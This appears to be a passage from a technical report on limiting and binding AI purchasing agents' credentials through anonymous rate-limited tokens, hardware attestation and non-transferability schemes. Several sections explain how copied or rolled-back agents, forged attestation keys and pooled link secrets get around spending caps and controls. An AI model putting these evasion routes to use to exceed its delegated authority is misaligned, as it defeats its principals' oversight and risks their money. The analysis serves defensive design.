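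The allowance doesn't have to raise the spending cap, because a verifier can always recognise a repeated token and refuse it. But if shops only compare records later, a dishonest operator can make m extra purchases per interval without being exposed. With monthly intervals, the operator could make m extra purchases on the last day of one month and m more on the first day of the next. Camenisch and colleagues therefore describe another version that counts repeats over any run of consecutive periods.

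### Signature counters

The signature counter in Ganesan's design, which has to go up with every request, is a much simpler way to detect copies. The service only has to store one number per key, and it doesn't have to share a database with anyone because the agent uses a different key for each service.

The drawback is that the service can link all the agent's visits. Camenisch and colleagues' scheme avoids this by giving every token a different serial number, so the service can link two visits only if they use the same token.

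Signature counters have some of the same limitations. Four copies that share one up-to-date counter never repeat a number, so the service doesn't detect them. An agent restored from a snapshot sends a number the service has already received, so it looks like a clone, and in Ganesan's design it loses its credential. A counter doesn't cap purchases by itself either, although a service that recognises the key can easily count the purchases made with it.

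### One person with several dispensers

The cap applies to each dispenser. An operator who opens four bank accounts under false names could get four dispensers and make 40 purchases a day without repeating a token. The issuer therefore has to stop people from registering more than once.

Rabaninejad, Abdolmaleki and colleagues, in *Attribute-Based Threshold Issuance Anonymous Counting Tokens*, propose a way to stop users from registering twice without trusting a single issuer. The user disguises a unique identifier, such as a social security number, and sends it to a group of issuers, each of which returns part of a signature. With enough parts, the user can assemble a complete signature on the undisguised identifier. The same identifier always produces the same signature, so the issuers can compare it with earlier signatures and reject a second registration without ever seeing the identifier.

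The user also registers a secret key, and every later credential depends on it. With this key, a person can make only one valid anonymous tag for each application. This should also help against copies. If an operator ran a hundred copies of an agent to cast a hundred votes, all of them would produce the same tag, and the application could count them as one voter.

Rabaninejad and colleagues describe their credentials as non-transferable because only someone with the secret key can use them. A copy of the agent has that key too, so by the stricter definition the credentials are only key-bound. Although no single issuer controls the system, it also depends on whoever assigns the social security numbers.

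### Rate-limited credentials for web agents

Interest in these schemes has grown because websites want to limit how much agents use their services. *Anonymous credentials* describes how one-time tokens could work on an AI platform. The user logs in to the platform and gets a fixed number of tokens (for example, 100 an hour), and the agent uses one for each request. The platform has a reason to enforce this limit because the issuer could stop trusting it if it gave users too many tokens. But each token adds about half a kilobyte of traffic when the issuer signs it, or about 500 kilobytes for 1,000 requests.

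Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials (ARC) let an agent make many tokens from one credential. Yun, Wood and Faz-Hernandez (2026), in *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography*, define a tag for each use:

tag = (m₁ + i)⁻¹ · T

Here m₁ is the agent's secret, i is a count that starts at 0, and T is a value calculated from the context, such as the name of the website. The agent proves that i is below the limit without revealing i, and the server refuses any tag it has seen before. The tag is much like the serial number of Camenisch and colleagues, but ARC has no equivalent of their second value, E. If two copies use the same i, the server learns that both requests came from one credential, but not whose it was. That is enough for a server that checks every tag before it grants a request.

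Four copies of an ARC credential with a limit of ten can make only ten successful requests between them in a given context. A companion draft, *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (Yun, 2026), explains how a website can also make credentials expire by accepting only those made for the current time window. The same organisation must issue the credentials and run the website, because checking a token requires the issuer's private key. Goodell and Aste advise against combining these roles, although ARC does prevent the organisation from linking a token to the customer who received the credential.

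ARC won't become a standard in this form because the IETF group responsible for it stopped work on 22 July 2026. According to the public history of the companion draft by Faz Hernandez and colleagues, the group couldn't find an attractive version that would keep uses unlinkable against an attacker with a quantum computer.

### Tokens that carry a balance

*Anonymous Credit Tokens* (Schlesinger, Katz and Faz-Hernandez, 2026) describes tokens (ACTs) that each contain a number of credits. To spend some, the agent reveals a nullifier, a one-time number that marks the token as used, and proves that the token contains enough credits. The issuer checks that nobody has used the nullifier before and returns a new token for the remaining balance, without learning what that balance is.

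The token records how much its holder has spent, which a single blinded signature does not. The bank could issue 200 credits a day, worth £1 each. After an £8 purchase, the agent would have a token for 192. The bank or the shop would still have to enforce the limit of £20 per purchase. The limit of ten purchases a day would need a second token with ten credits, because 200 credits could otherwise pay for 200 purchases of £1.

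Copies can use ARC tokens in parallel, but they have to take turns with an ACT token. If four copies each have the same ACT token for 200 credits, the first to spend gets a new token with the whole remaining allowance, and the nullifier that the other three have is no longer valid. Those three can continue only if the first copy passes them the latest token. ACT therefore comes closest to leaving a single successor, but that successor is whichever copy spends first, which may be the thief's copy.

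This arrangement makes restarts riskier. An agent restored from an old snapshot has a used token, so it can't buy anything. An agent that crashes after paying but before saving the new token could lose the rest of its allowance unless the issuer can resend the same response.

The issuer gets some power to revoke permissions in return. In the slides *Anonymous Credit Tokens Privacy Pass Integration*, Schlesinger points out that an issuer can cut off a token by refusing to return the balance. The issuer can't search for a misbehaving agent's token, so it has to wait until the agent next presents it. Schlesinger also reports that Cloudflare and Google were exploring ACT as a way to limit AI agents' requests.

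### Limits for each site and limits overall

ACT is one of several methods in a wider proposal, *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026). In MoLE, an "anchor" that already has a relationship with a user vouches for that user to a "moderator", which controls access to a website. The moderator then issues its own credential and updates it at each visit. One intended use is an agent that browses on a user's behalf. The website can't tell from the credential whether it is dealing with the agent or the user. If the agent breaks the rules, the moderator can reduce what the credential allows, so the user bears the consequences without being named.

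A copy might ask for a new credential to escape its history. To prevent this, *MoLE Protocols* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026) allows each endorsement from an anchor to produce only one valid nullifier per time period, and the moderator rejects repeats. This safeguard depends on the anchor, however. If users can rely on existing credentials from an issuer that takes no part in the system, there is no limit on how many endorsements one user can collect.

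Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, adapt MoLE to automated agents. An agent registers with an anchor, which might require proof that the agent's operator is a registered company. The agent can then use one endorsement with any number of moderators, but only once with each in a given time window. They calculate the nullifier from both the moderator's domain name and the time window, so the agent can visit different moderators. They note that the MoLE draft seems to leave the name out. Without it, two moderators that compared records would also see the same nullifier and could link the agent's visits.

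Using a separate nullifier for each site protects privacy, but it allows a full quota at every site. Rescorla and Barnes acknowledge that two clients can together exceed a rate limit if they use different sites. This hardly matters to a website that only wants to protect its own servers, but it matters a great deal to someone whose agent may spend £200 a day at any grocer. If four copies each went to a different grocer with its own moderator, and each grocer allowed ten purchases, the copies could spend £200 each, or £800 in total, without breaking any grocer's limit.

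To cap the total, the shops have to check a common record, and the token's serial number has to be the same at every shop, as in the scheme of Camenisch and colleagues. The shops could also share one moderator, which would see every purchase attempt and could refuse any of them. The moderator wouldn't know who the customers were, but it would be the kind of control point Goodell and Aste set out to avoid.

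## Can hardware tie a credential to one running agent?

Hardware can keep an agent's private key on one machine and show a verifier which program controls the key. Current hardware doesn't show that only one copy of that program is running, so the issuer or the shop still has to count copies or purchases. The verifier also has to trust the company that made the chip.

### Keys that stay in the hardware

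The purchasing agent in the earlier examples could keep its private key in an ordinary file. It could instead use a security chip, such as the Trusted Platform Module (TPM) found in most modern computers. The agent's software has the chip create the key pair, and the chip returns the public key and keeps the private one. When the shop sends a nonce, the software passes it to the chip, which returns a signature. The chip has no command that reveals a private key of this kind, so someone who copies the agent's files or takes a snapshot of its memory doesn't get the key.

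A trusted execution environment does something similar for running software. Intel's SGX protects part of a program, called an enclave, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine. The protected software generates its key in memory that the host's operating system can't read. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) describes this as separating the company that runs the chip, the company that secures it, and the customer who controls the data.

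An enclave can keep its key across a restart by sealing it, which means encrypting it with another key that only the same processor can derive. *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (Briongos, Karame and colleagues, 2026) explains that SGX's sealing key depends on both the machine and the program or its developer. Somebody who copies the sealed file to another machine can't open it there.

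### How attestation works

A shop that receives a public key can't tell whether the private key is in a chip or in a text file. Attestation gives it evidence. The details differ between manufacturers, but the process can work like this:

1. The verifier sends a nonce.
2. The protected program makes a key pair and puts a hash of the public key and the nonce into a free field of the attestation report.
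3. The hardware adds a measurement, which is a hash of the code that the machine loaded at the start, along with details of the machine and its firmware. It signs the report with an attestation key.
4. The verifier checks the signature and follows a chain of certificates up to the manufacturer's root key.
5. The verifier compares the measurement with the one it expects. If they match, it accepts the public key as belonging to that program.

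For the last step, someone must have read the program's code, checked that it never gives out the private key, and published the program's measurement. Otherwise the verifier knows only that the hardware is protecting an unknown program.

The measurement also leaves out much of an agent. The purchasing agent reads web pages and builds up a memory after it starts, so a hash taken at the start can't cover them. If the agent calls a language model over the internet, the model runs on another company's machine, which needs its own attestation. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's system, notes that the hardware protects the execution environment and not the program inside it. If a flaw in the program leaks its key, running the program on a protected machine won't prevent the leak.

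### A machine, a program or one run

An issuer can use hardware to bind a credential to three different things.

| Bound to | Evidence | What it prevents | What is still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| A machine | A key in the machine's chip, or the chip's identifier | Using the credential elsewhere | Several agents on that machine can use it |
| A program | The measurement | A modified program getting the key | The operator can run the same program many times |
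| One run of a program | A key made during that run and never saved | A second run using the same key | A second run can ask for its own credential |

Two enclaves that run the same code have the same measurement. Briongos and colleagues point out that SGX can't distinguish them even when both are on one machine, and Intel acknowledges this. If a bank attests one enclave and gives it a secret, which the enclave then seals to disk, every enclave running the same code on that machine can open the file. The operator can start as many of these enclaves as the machine can hold.

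SGX prevents anyone from copying an enclave's live memory into another enclave, so a key that exists only in that memory belongs to one run. The purchasing agent could make such a key when it starts, and the bank could issue a credential for that key and refuse to issue a second one for the same permission.

This is probably the closest current hardware comes to tying a credential to one running agent, but it depends on the bank as much as on the hardware. If the agent crashes, it loses its key and has to ask for a new credential. The bank can't tell from the new attestation report whether the old run has stopped or the operator wants two agents. It could cancel the first credential, which only works if the shop checks for cancellations, or make the new agent wait until that credential expires.

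### The Agent Authenticator

The Agent Authenticator, which Ganesan proposed in November 2026, is a separate program that holds an agent's keys in secure hardware and signs on the agent's behalf. Ganesan treats the agent's language model and every program it starts as untrusted. The model can request a signature but never receives a private key.

When the purchasing agent first uses a new shop, the authenticator makes a key for that agent and shop only, and sends the shop an attestation. It then shows the person a plain-language mandate, which they sign with a passkey, the kind of key people already use on phones and laptops instead of a password. The mandate names the agent's key, the shop, the permitted actions, the required level of hardware protection and an end date. It lists any actions that need fresh approval and states whether the agent may sub-delegate.

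The authenticator checks the mandate before signing each purchase. It gets the shop's address from the software that manages the agent's network connections, not from the model, so a fake shop might fool the model but couldn't get a signature that the real shop would accept. If the mandate requires approval for a change, such as a new delivery address, the authenticator sends a summary to the person's phone, and the approval covers only that change.

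Ganesan defines four assurance levels, so that a shop doesn't need to understand each manufacturer's attestation format:

| Level | Where the key is | What is protected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ordinary software | Neither the key nor the agent's code has hardware protection |
| 1 | The operating system's key store, or a cloud workload identity | Software controls protect the key |
| 2 | Dedicated secure hardware, such as a TPM | Hardware protects the key but not the agent's code |
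| 3 | A trusted execution environment | Hardware protects the key and isolates the agent's code |

The difference between levels 2 and 3 matters for copying. On a laptop at level 2, nobody can extract the key, but another program might ask the authenticator to use it. The authenticator is supposed to sign only for processes it launched, but Ganesan acknowledges that this is a software check, which somebody with administrator rights can defeat. The laptop's owner usually has those rights and could connect several copies of the agent to one authenticator. The signature counter wouldn't expose the copies, because they would all share it.

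When a session moves from a laptop to the cloud, the cloud agent gets a new key rather than a copy of the laptop's key, and the new key needs its own attestation. The agent also gets a new credential under a child mandate, which can't allow more than the original mandate or lower its required assurance level. This is better than copying the agent's files, because the service can revoke each credential separately. But the laptop's credential remains valid until its mandate expires or somebody revokes it, so the shop would have to count both agents' purchases towards the same daily limit.

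In the cloud, a credential lasts for one task, and a key service can release keys only to an environment with the expected measurement. Two copies of that environment would have the same measurement, so the service would need to record which copy had already received the key.

The design still has no full implementation, and Ganesan's security analysis is informal. The paper applies the design to five real incidents, including a 2025 attack in which malicious software packages collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines. Ganesan expects the design would have blocked this attack because there would have been no credentials on disk to collect. That is plausible but has not been tested.

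### Stolen tokens and copied instances

Agents can also use existing standards that bind access tokens to keys, such as Demonstration of Proof-of-Possession (DPoP), an extension of OAuth. The agent signs every request with its key, so a thief who finds the token in a log can't use it, as Otsuka and colleagues explain. However, DPoP doesn't require the key to be in hardware, so a copy of the agent that includes the key file can still use the token.

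SPIFFE, a standard for identifying running software, gives each process a short-lived credential instead of a permanent password. In SPIRE, its main implementation, a program on each machine checks any process that asks for a credential. These checks may cover the user account, the packaged program's hash and the cloud provider's records. This stops an unrelated process from getting the agent's identity. But if the operator starts five copies of the agent in the normal way, all five can pass. Otsuka and colleagues note that this kind of identity, called workload identity, can distinguish the processes but doesn't limit how many there are.

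WIMSE, a related IETF effort, adds proof tokens, which an agent uses to sign the details of each request. A request may pass through several servers, and an ordinary encrypted connection identifies the agent only to the first. The signature lets later servers check who made the request. The payments company Block has used SPIFFE, WIMSE and OAuth together in production.

| Method | Does it stop somebody who steals only the token? | Does it stop a copied instance? |
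|---|---|---|
| Bearer token | No | No |
| DPoP with the key in a file | Yes | No, if the copy includes the key |
| DPoP with the key in hardware | Yes | On another machine, yes; on the same machine, only if the hardware refuses to sign for the copy |
| SPIFFE certificate | Yes, because it also requires a private key | No, if the copy includes the key or passes the checks for a new certificate |
| WIMSE proof token | Yes | No, if the copy includes the key |

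None of these standards was meant to enforce a limit of one instance. Operators often want many instances of a web service, and SPIRE makes it easy to issue credentials to all of them.

### Copies on other machines

Otsuka and colleagues argue that trusted execution environments make cloning harder but don't prevent it, because an operator can replicate these environments across machines. They list detecting such replicas as an open research problem. A verifier that checks only the measurement will accept both the purchasing agent on one server and an identical agent on another.

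The simplest solution is to also check which machine the agent is running on. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, notes that the major systems all provide an identifier unique to the processor. If the bank puts this identifier in the credential, a copy on a second machine won't match it. But the bank would have to issue a new credential whenever the agent moved to another machine, and copies on the original machine could still match.

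Identical measurements also allow what Sakurai calls a diversion attack, in which a shop thinks it is connected to one agent but somebody has redirected the connection to another with the same measurement. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) points out that, for servers, a valid identity and a valid attestation aren't enough if they belong to different endpoints. It proposes tying the attestation to a key that the server is using for the current connection. A shop should likewise require an agent's attestation, credential and current request to involve the same key.

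### Cloning and rollback inside enclaves

An operator might put the purchase counter inside an enclave, where nobody can edit it. Researchers have found two ways around this. *The Forking Way* (2024) describes an enclave that saves its state to disk after every update. If s₀ is the starting state and i₁ and i₂ are two inputs, the enclave should go through

s₁ = f(s₀, i₁)

s₂ = f(s₁, i₂)

where f is the program's rule for updating its state. The operator can instead restart the enclave after the first input and give it the old saved state. It then calculates

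s₂′ = f(s₀, i₂)

as though the first input had never arrived. For the purchasing agent, s₀ could be a count of zero and each input a purchase. After the rollback, the enclave has approved two purchases but has a count of one. Encryption doesn't help, because the old state is a genuine one that the enclave saved itself.

The other way is to start a second enclave with the same code, which then keeps its own separate count.

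Briongos and colleagues examined 72 proposed applications of SGX and found that 14 were vulnerable to cloning. Three of these used a counter that can only go up, which protected them from rollback but not from cloning. The other 11 had no protection against either. The researchers counted an application as vulnerable only if an attacker could gain something from the attack, so the remaining 58 may also be possible to clone.

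Some of the vulnerable applications used an enclave as a go-between to hide who was making a request. An operator could reduce each user's anonymity set by cloning the enclave and dividing the users between the clones. Goodell and Aste's authentication provider would face the same danger if it ran in an enclave. If 1,000 users arrived in an hour and the provider secretly divided them among ten clones, each user would hide among only about 100.

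Briongos and colleagues had earlier built CloneBuster, which lets an enclave detect clones on the same machine by how they compete for the processor's cache. It detected clones accurately, scoring up to 0.99 out of 1 on a standard measure, even when another program was using the cache heavily. But it can't detect a clone on a different machine. They conclude that a complete solution requires a trusted third party, either a single one or a distributed one like a ledger. For the purchasing agent, that could be the bank or the shared record of used keys, both of which can limit purchases without special hardware.

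### Physical attacks and the vendors' responses

In 2025, researchers published three attacks on protected memory, called WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. All three require physical access to the machine. Intel (2025) acknowledged that WireTap and Battering RAM could expose SGX's attestation keys. With a stolen attestation key, an attacker can make an unprotected program look like it is running in protected hardware. The attacker could then run any number of copies, and each would appear to meet the shop's requirements.

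TEE.fail also works on newer server memory. SecurityWeek reports that the equipment costs under $1,000. It also reports that the researchers used the attack to defeat attestation for Nvidia's graphics processors, which depends on a protected virtual machine. Language models usually run on such processors, so the attack weakens proof of which model an agent is using.

The manufacturers don't regard these attacks as failures of their products. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that such physical attacks are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no plans for a fix for the same reason. Intel does offer a memory-integrity mode on newer processors that adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM. As of 2026, Sakurai thinks it is unrealistic to wait for robust hardware fixes.

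The usual reply, that attackers can't reach machines in guarded cloud data centres, is a good answer for a customer who fears a thief. It is less convincing to a shop that fears the agent's own operator, who may have the server in their office. An attestation report can't rule this out because, as *Proof of Cloud* (2025) points out, it doesn't reveal where the machine is.

Several proposals would therefore add a statement about who controls the machine. In Sakurai's proposal, an organisation signs the identifier of each processor it manages, and the verifier compares this with the identifier in the attestation evidence. This added about 5 milliseconds in tests. The check should work even if an attacker has stolen another machine's attestation key, because the manufacturer's certificate ties that key to the machine it came from. Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026) describe a similar statement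 for Intel's systems in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*. Their format has no way to cancel a statement, and Intel's tool makes each one valid for five years by default. They advise issuers to keep the period short because a company might sell a server before its statement expires.

These proposals work only if the organisation that signs for the machine is honest and guards the machine well. Proof of Cloud explicitly adds the data centre's operator to the parties the verifier must trust. It argues that cloud companies have a reputation to protect, which is a reasonable argument for trusting a large provider but not an unknown company with one server.

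### Attacks without physical access

Work published in 2026 shows that attackers don't always need to touch the machine. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the secret behind the attestation keys of EPYC Milan, AMD's first generation of processors with SEV-SNP, using only software. AMD had designed these keys so that a chip with old firmware couldn't pretend to be up to date. In simplified form, each firmware version v has a secret

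Sᵥ₋₁ = H(Sᵥ)

where H is a hash function that nobody can reverse. A chip with version 5 can calculate the secret for version 4 but not for version 6. The root secret is at the top of this chain, so an attacker who has it can calculate the secret for every version and forge a report from any of them.

AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* describes the first part of the attack as a legacy problem that AMD mitigated in 2021 and that modern firmware prevents. But Shen and Qin assume that the attacker controls the server and can install older firmware. A forged report can list the latest firmware version, so a shop can't protect itself just by requiring an update. It could refuse all reports from that generation of processors, or accept them only from operators it trusts.

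Other flaws have been easier to repair. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) examined the feature that moves a running protected virtual machine to another server and found five vulnerabilities, one of which would have let the host take full control of the protected machine. Intel has fixed all five. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* reports a flaw in some newer processors, and AMD has released or planned fixes for it. Exploiting the flaw requires administrator rights, which a server's operator normally has.

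Hardware protection is still worth having because it stops the common thefts in which malicious software collects key files, and it forces a dishonest operator to do much more than copy a folder. Few operators would go to that trouble for a permission worth £200 a day, but an operator might if they could use one stolen attestation key for thousands of fake agents.

### The manufacturer as a trusted authority

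A credential that depends on attestation still needs a trusted authority in the ordinary sense. The shop relies on the manufacturer to certify only genuine chips, protect its root key and write sound firmware. If the manufacturer certified a false attestation key, the shop couldn't detect it cryptographically. Ganesan lists dependence on the attestation roots of hardware and cloud companies among the design's limitations.

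Very few companies make server processors, whereas anyone can become an issuer for the verifiers that choose to accept them. A designer could still claim that no single manufacturer is universally trusted, as Goodell and Aste do about issuers, because there are several. But a person whose shop accepts only Intel and AMD processors has to trust one of the two, which is hard to reconcile with Goodell and Aste's aim of avoiding control points.

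The manufacturer may also learn something about how people use its chips. AMD provides the certificates that verifiers need, and a verifier looks up each one by the chip's identifier. If a shop requested a certificate every time it checked an agent, AMD could see when the shop was dealing with a particular machine. Shops can largely avoid this by storing the certificates.

### Hiding the device

The chip's identifier can also undo the protection of separate keys. If the purchasing agent uses a different key at each shop but sends the same processor identifier, two shops can compare records and link its visits. The identifier might cover many customers' agents on a shared cloud server, but on a home computer it probably points to one household. Ganesan suggests sending shops only the assurance level, which helps if another service checks the full attestation first, though that service still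 sees the identifier.

Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA) lets a chip prove that it is approved without revealing which chip it is. An issuer gives each approved chip a secret credential, and the chip later uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that it has one. Slamanig reports that every TPM includes such a scheme and that Intel built a related one, Enhanced Privacy ID, into SGX. Together they are on billions of devices, the largest deployment of technology close to anonymous credentials. These schemes don't carry attributes, so a DAA proof could show that an agent's key is in approved hardware, but the bank would still have to certify the permission to spend £20.

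With DAA, the verifier still has to trust the chips and whoever approves them. DAA may also make a broken chip harder to find. If somebody extracts one chip's secret and gives it to 1,000 agents, each can produce a proof that appears to come from some genuine device. A partial remedy is a pseudonym that stays the same within one context, which Slamanig describes as an optional feature of anonymous credentials. A shop could then notice 1,000 agents using the same pseudonym, but it could also link all of an honest agent's visits. Different shops would see different pseudonyms for the same device.

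Hiding the device's identity conflicts with the main defence against physical attacks. Sakurai's proposal and Intel's ownership statements both work by identifying the machine, so a shop can't use them if the machine stays anonymous.

The bank could reduce this conflict by checking the hardware when it issues the credential, instead of at every purchase. A protected program could make the purchasing agent's 70 keys, blind them and include a hash of the blinded keys in its attestation report. The bank would check the report, the machine's identifier and its owner before signing. The shop and the authentication provider would see no device identifier, and the bank still couldn't recognise the keys when the agent used them. Goodell and Aste don't propose this, but it would fit their protocol.

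The bank would learn which machine each customer's agent runs on, and the authentication provider would have to trust the bank's check. An attestation wouldn't reveal a later break-in, but the bank could ask for a new one before it signed each day's keys. The program would also have to keep the private keys out of sealed storage, where a clone could find them, so a crash would destroy any unused keys.

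## Can an agent be stopped from sharing or lending its permission?

Nobody can fully stop an agent from lending its permission while it can communicate with other agents, because it can use its own credential on another agent's behalf without sharing its key. Designers can still discourage agents from giving their keys away, but cryptographers designed the main deterrents for people, and several work badly on software.

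### Making a shared credential expensive

*An Efficient System for Non-transferable Anonymous Credentials with Optional Anonymity Revocation* (Camenisch and Lysyanskaya, 2001) describes two such deterrents. Goodell and Aste objected to the master key in this scheme.

With PKI-assured non-transferability, anyone who shares a credential also shares a valuable secret from outside the credential system, such as the key to their bank account. (PKI stands for public-key infrastructure, the authorities and certificates that connect public keys to their owners.) It works as follows:

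1. The user shows a certification authority the public key for the bank account, and the authority checks that it belongs to the user.
2. The user encrypts the matching private key so that only someone with the user's master secret can decrypt it. The user also proves that the encrypted message contains the right key.
3. The authority publishes the encrypted key.

A friend who gets the master secret can look up the published record, decrypt the bank key and empty the account, so few people would lend a bus pass if doing so meant sharing that secret.

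This deterrent needs an authority that everyone trusts to check the outside keys. It also needs users to have a suitable key, and Camenisch and Lysyanskaya point out that many don't. The two therefore propose all-or-nothing non-transferability, in which sharing one credential means sharing all of them.

In their scheme, a user has one master secret x and a separate random secret s for each organisation. Each organisation knows the user by a tag

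P = aˣbˢ

where a and b are public numbers. To use a credential, the user needs x, s and the organisation's signature. Without the deterrent, a user could give a friend x and the s for one organisation, and the friend could use only that organisation's credential. To prevent this, every organisation makes the user encrypt s under a public key that matches x, and publishes the result along with its own signature. Anyone who learns x can then collect everything else from the public records.

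### Circular encryption

The user in this scheme has to encrypt secret keys under one another, and sometimes a key under itself. It's like locking the key to box A in box B and the key to box B in box A. Someone with either key can open both boxes, as intended. But the usual definitions of secure encryption don't guarantee that the encrypted keys stay secret from someone who has neither key, because they don't cover messages that contain the decryption key itself.

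Camenisch and Lysyanskaya call their solution circular encryption. To encrypt a message m, the user picks a random number r and publishes two things:

E(r) and H(r) ⊕ m

E is an ordinary encryption method, H is a hash function, and ⊕ compares two strings of bits and writes 1 wherever they differ. If m is 1011 and H(r) is 0110, the published string is 1101. Someone with the decryption key recovers r, recalculates H(r), and combines it with 1101 to get 1011. It doesn't matter that m is a key, because the ordinary encryption only has to protect the random number r.

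The security proof treats the hash function as if its outputs were truly random. The encrypted records must also hide whose public key the user encrypted them with, since otherwise anyone could use them to link the user's accounts at different organisations.

The deterrent adds computation and storage to opening an account. Each side needs about 200 exponentiations to set up a pseudonym, while showing a credential takes about 22. The organisation also has to store about 25,000 bits per user, or roughly 300 megabytes for 100,000 customers. These figures assume 1,024-bit keys, which are shorter than designers would choose today, but the burden would be small for a bank.

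### Why an agent has less to lose

All-or-nothing sharing doesn't deter an operator from copying its own agent. It deters people because they don't want a friend to have their whole identity. An operator with four copies of the purchasing agent has the master secret, every s and every signature in each copy, but hasn't given anything to anyone else.

PKI-assured non-transferability could discourage an agent from sharing its master secret with a stranger's agent. But the agent probably owns nothing it fears losing, so the secret would have to unlock something its principal values, such as a bank account. Suppose the permission to shop is worth £1,400 over the week and the account contains £10,000. An attacker who stole the master secret could then take £10,000, although the principal had meant to risk only £1,400.

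This conflicts with the principle of least privilege, which *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) describes as giving each part of a system only the privileges it needs for its task. It's a particularly bad idea for agents because their secrets often leak by accident. People have left secrets in public files on GitHub, and these would do far more damage if each one unlocked its owner's bank account.

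The principal could keep the master secret on a phone and let the agent ask for each signature, but then the agent couldn't work while the phone was off. Or each agent could have its own master secret. A thief who stole it would get only that agent's permissions, but for the same reason the agent's operator would have little to fear from sharing them.

Camenisch and Lysyanskaya also describe one-time credentials that reveal the holder's master secret if used twice. With all-or-nothing sharing, the verifier could then use every credential the holder has. They see this as a strong reason not to cheat. But an agent restored from an old snapshot after a server crash could reuse a credential by accident, which would let the verifier use all of its principal's credentials.

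### Link secrets

AnonCreds, a widely used format for anonymous credentials, keeps the master secret but leaves out the threat meant to discourage sharing. Hyperledger's *AnonCreds Specification* calls this secret a link secret. The holder sends a blinded version to each issuer, which signs it together with the holder's attributes without seeing the secret itself. When showing several credentials, the holder can prove that they all contain the same link secret without revealing it.

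The specification defines a holder as a software component that a person or organisation uses. A link secret therefore identifies a wallet more directly than a person, and an agent can use one without any change. However, it does not protect against copying, because a copied wallet contains the same secret.

*Anonymous credentials 2.0* (Lodder and Khovratovich, 2019), a draft of the next version, would have restricted which agents could use a credential. The draft uses "agent" for any program that holds credentials, not specifically one with a language model. The owner creates a "policy address", the issuer includes it in the credential, and an agent then has to prove that the owner has authorised it. This would stop an agent that had obtained the credential but not the authorisation. A full copy of an authorised agent would presumably have both, so this check would not stop it.

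### Registered identifiers in LinkDID

*LinkDID* (Song, 2025) binds credentials to identifiers on a blockchain. The holder registers a hash of each identifier and its private key. To use a credential, the holder proves in zero knowledge that it belongs to a registered identifier whose private key they know, without revealing which identifier it is. Presenting credentials took 3.31 seconds on consumer hardware.

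Song calls these credentials non-transferable, but assumes in the security analysis that holders won't share their private keys because doing so would be irrational. That assumption may be fair for a person with valuable accounts, but operators routinely copy agents' keys.

LinkDID penalizes some sharing. If a holder presents credentials from several identifiers together, a verifier can require the holder to merge those identifiers permanently, which requires the private keys for all of them. If two agents exchange keys so that one can present both agents' credentials, the system treats their identifiers as one person's after the merge. The two agents can then take part in an event such as a vote only once between them, and blocklisting one also blocklists the other.

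Two agents that merge their identifiers also put each other's keys at risk. To help people who lose a key, LinkDID lets a holder replace it by proving that they know another key in the merged group and which identifiers the group contains. Either agent could use this procedure to lock the other out, and a copy of a single agent with several merged identifiers could use it to lock out the original. Song doesn't discuss either case, but both follow from the recovery rules. An operator who controls all the agents may not mind this risk, but a principal would.

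### Biometric binding

An issuer can also bind a credential to someone's body. *SoK* distinguishes visible biometric binding, which lets the verifier link visits, from hidden binding, which doesn't. The Horcrux Protocol is an example of visible binding because it connects a person's DIDs to their biometric data. Russell Impagliazzo and Sara Miner More proposed hidden binding for anonymous credentials.

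An agent has no face or fingerprint, so a biometric check can only involve its principal. If the bank checks the principal's face only once, when it issues the credential, the agent can afterwards share that credential as easily as any other credential. If the shop requires a face scan for every purchase, the principal has to be available ten times a day. That would be reasonable for an occasional £500 purchase, but not for routine purchases such as printer paper, which the agent is supposed to handle without the principal.

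People can also sell their biometric identity. Song cites a "puppeteer attack" in which an attacker pays somebody, typically as little as $10, to go through identification for them.

A check on the principal could at least limit how many agents get a permission. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an issuer should give each person at most one credential showing that they are human. The person would have a different pseudonym at each service, and nobody could link the pseudonyms. If a person's agent broke a website's rules, the website could ban the pseudonym, and the person couldn't use the same credential to open another account there. This would give the person a reason to keep the agent from lending its access.

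Goodell and Aste object to biometrics because people can't change them. A biometric identifier can link all of a person's transactions together, possibly in a permanent record.

### Binding and pooling

Binding stops the simplest kind of pooling. In the wine example, the shop could ask for proof that A's permission and B's proof of age contain the same link secret, and the two agents couldn't give it. According to Camenisch and Lysyanskaya, binding prevents this pooling even when users trust each other completely.

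This assumes that the two agents have different secrets. The issuers sign the link secret without seeing it, so they can't tell whether two customers have chosen the same one. A company that runs agents for both Anna and Ben could give the agents one link secret before either applied for a credential. Anna's permission and Ben's proof of age would then appear to belong to the same customer. All-or-nothing sharing discourages people from doing this because Anna and Ben would each get the other's whole identity, but it doesn't deter a company that already controls both agents. To prevent such sharing, an issuer would have to make sure that each secret belongs to only one principal, which brings back some central check.

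| Binding | What a holder gives away by sharing the key | What changes when an operator copies its own agent | Effect on pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKI-assured | An outside secret, such as a bank key | Nothing, because the copy already has the master secret | Stops it if the holders have different master secrets |
| All-or-nothing | All the holder's credentials | Nothing, because the copy already has them | The same |
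| AnonCreds link secret | The means to use the credentials stored with it | Nothing | The same |
| LinkDID | The identifier, and possibly others merged with it | The copy may be able to lock out the original | Verifiers can force the identifiers to merge |
| Biometric check at issue | Only the credential | Nothing | None, unless verifiers can compare the biometric data |

### Does the privacy objection apply to agents?

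Goodell and Aste reject master keys because someone can force a person to prove that two credentials are both theirs. An agent's records can expose its principal's private life, even if the agent has none of its own to protect.

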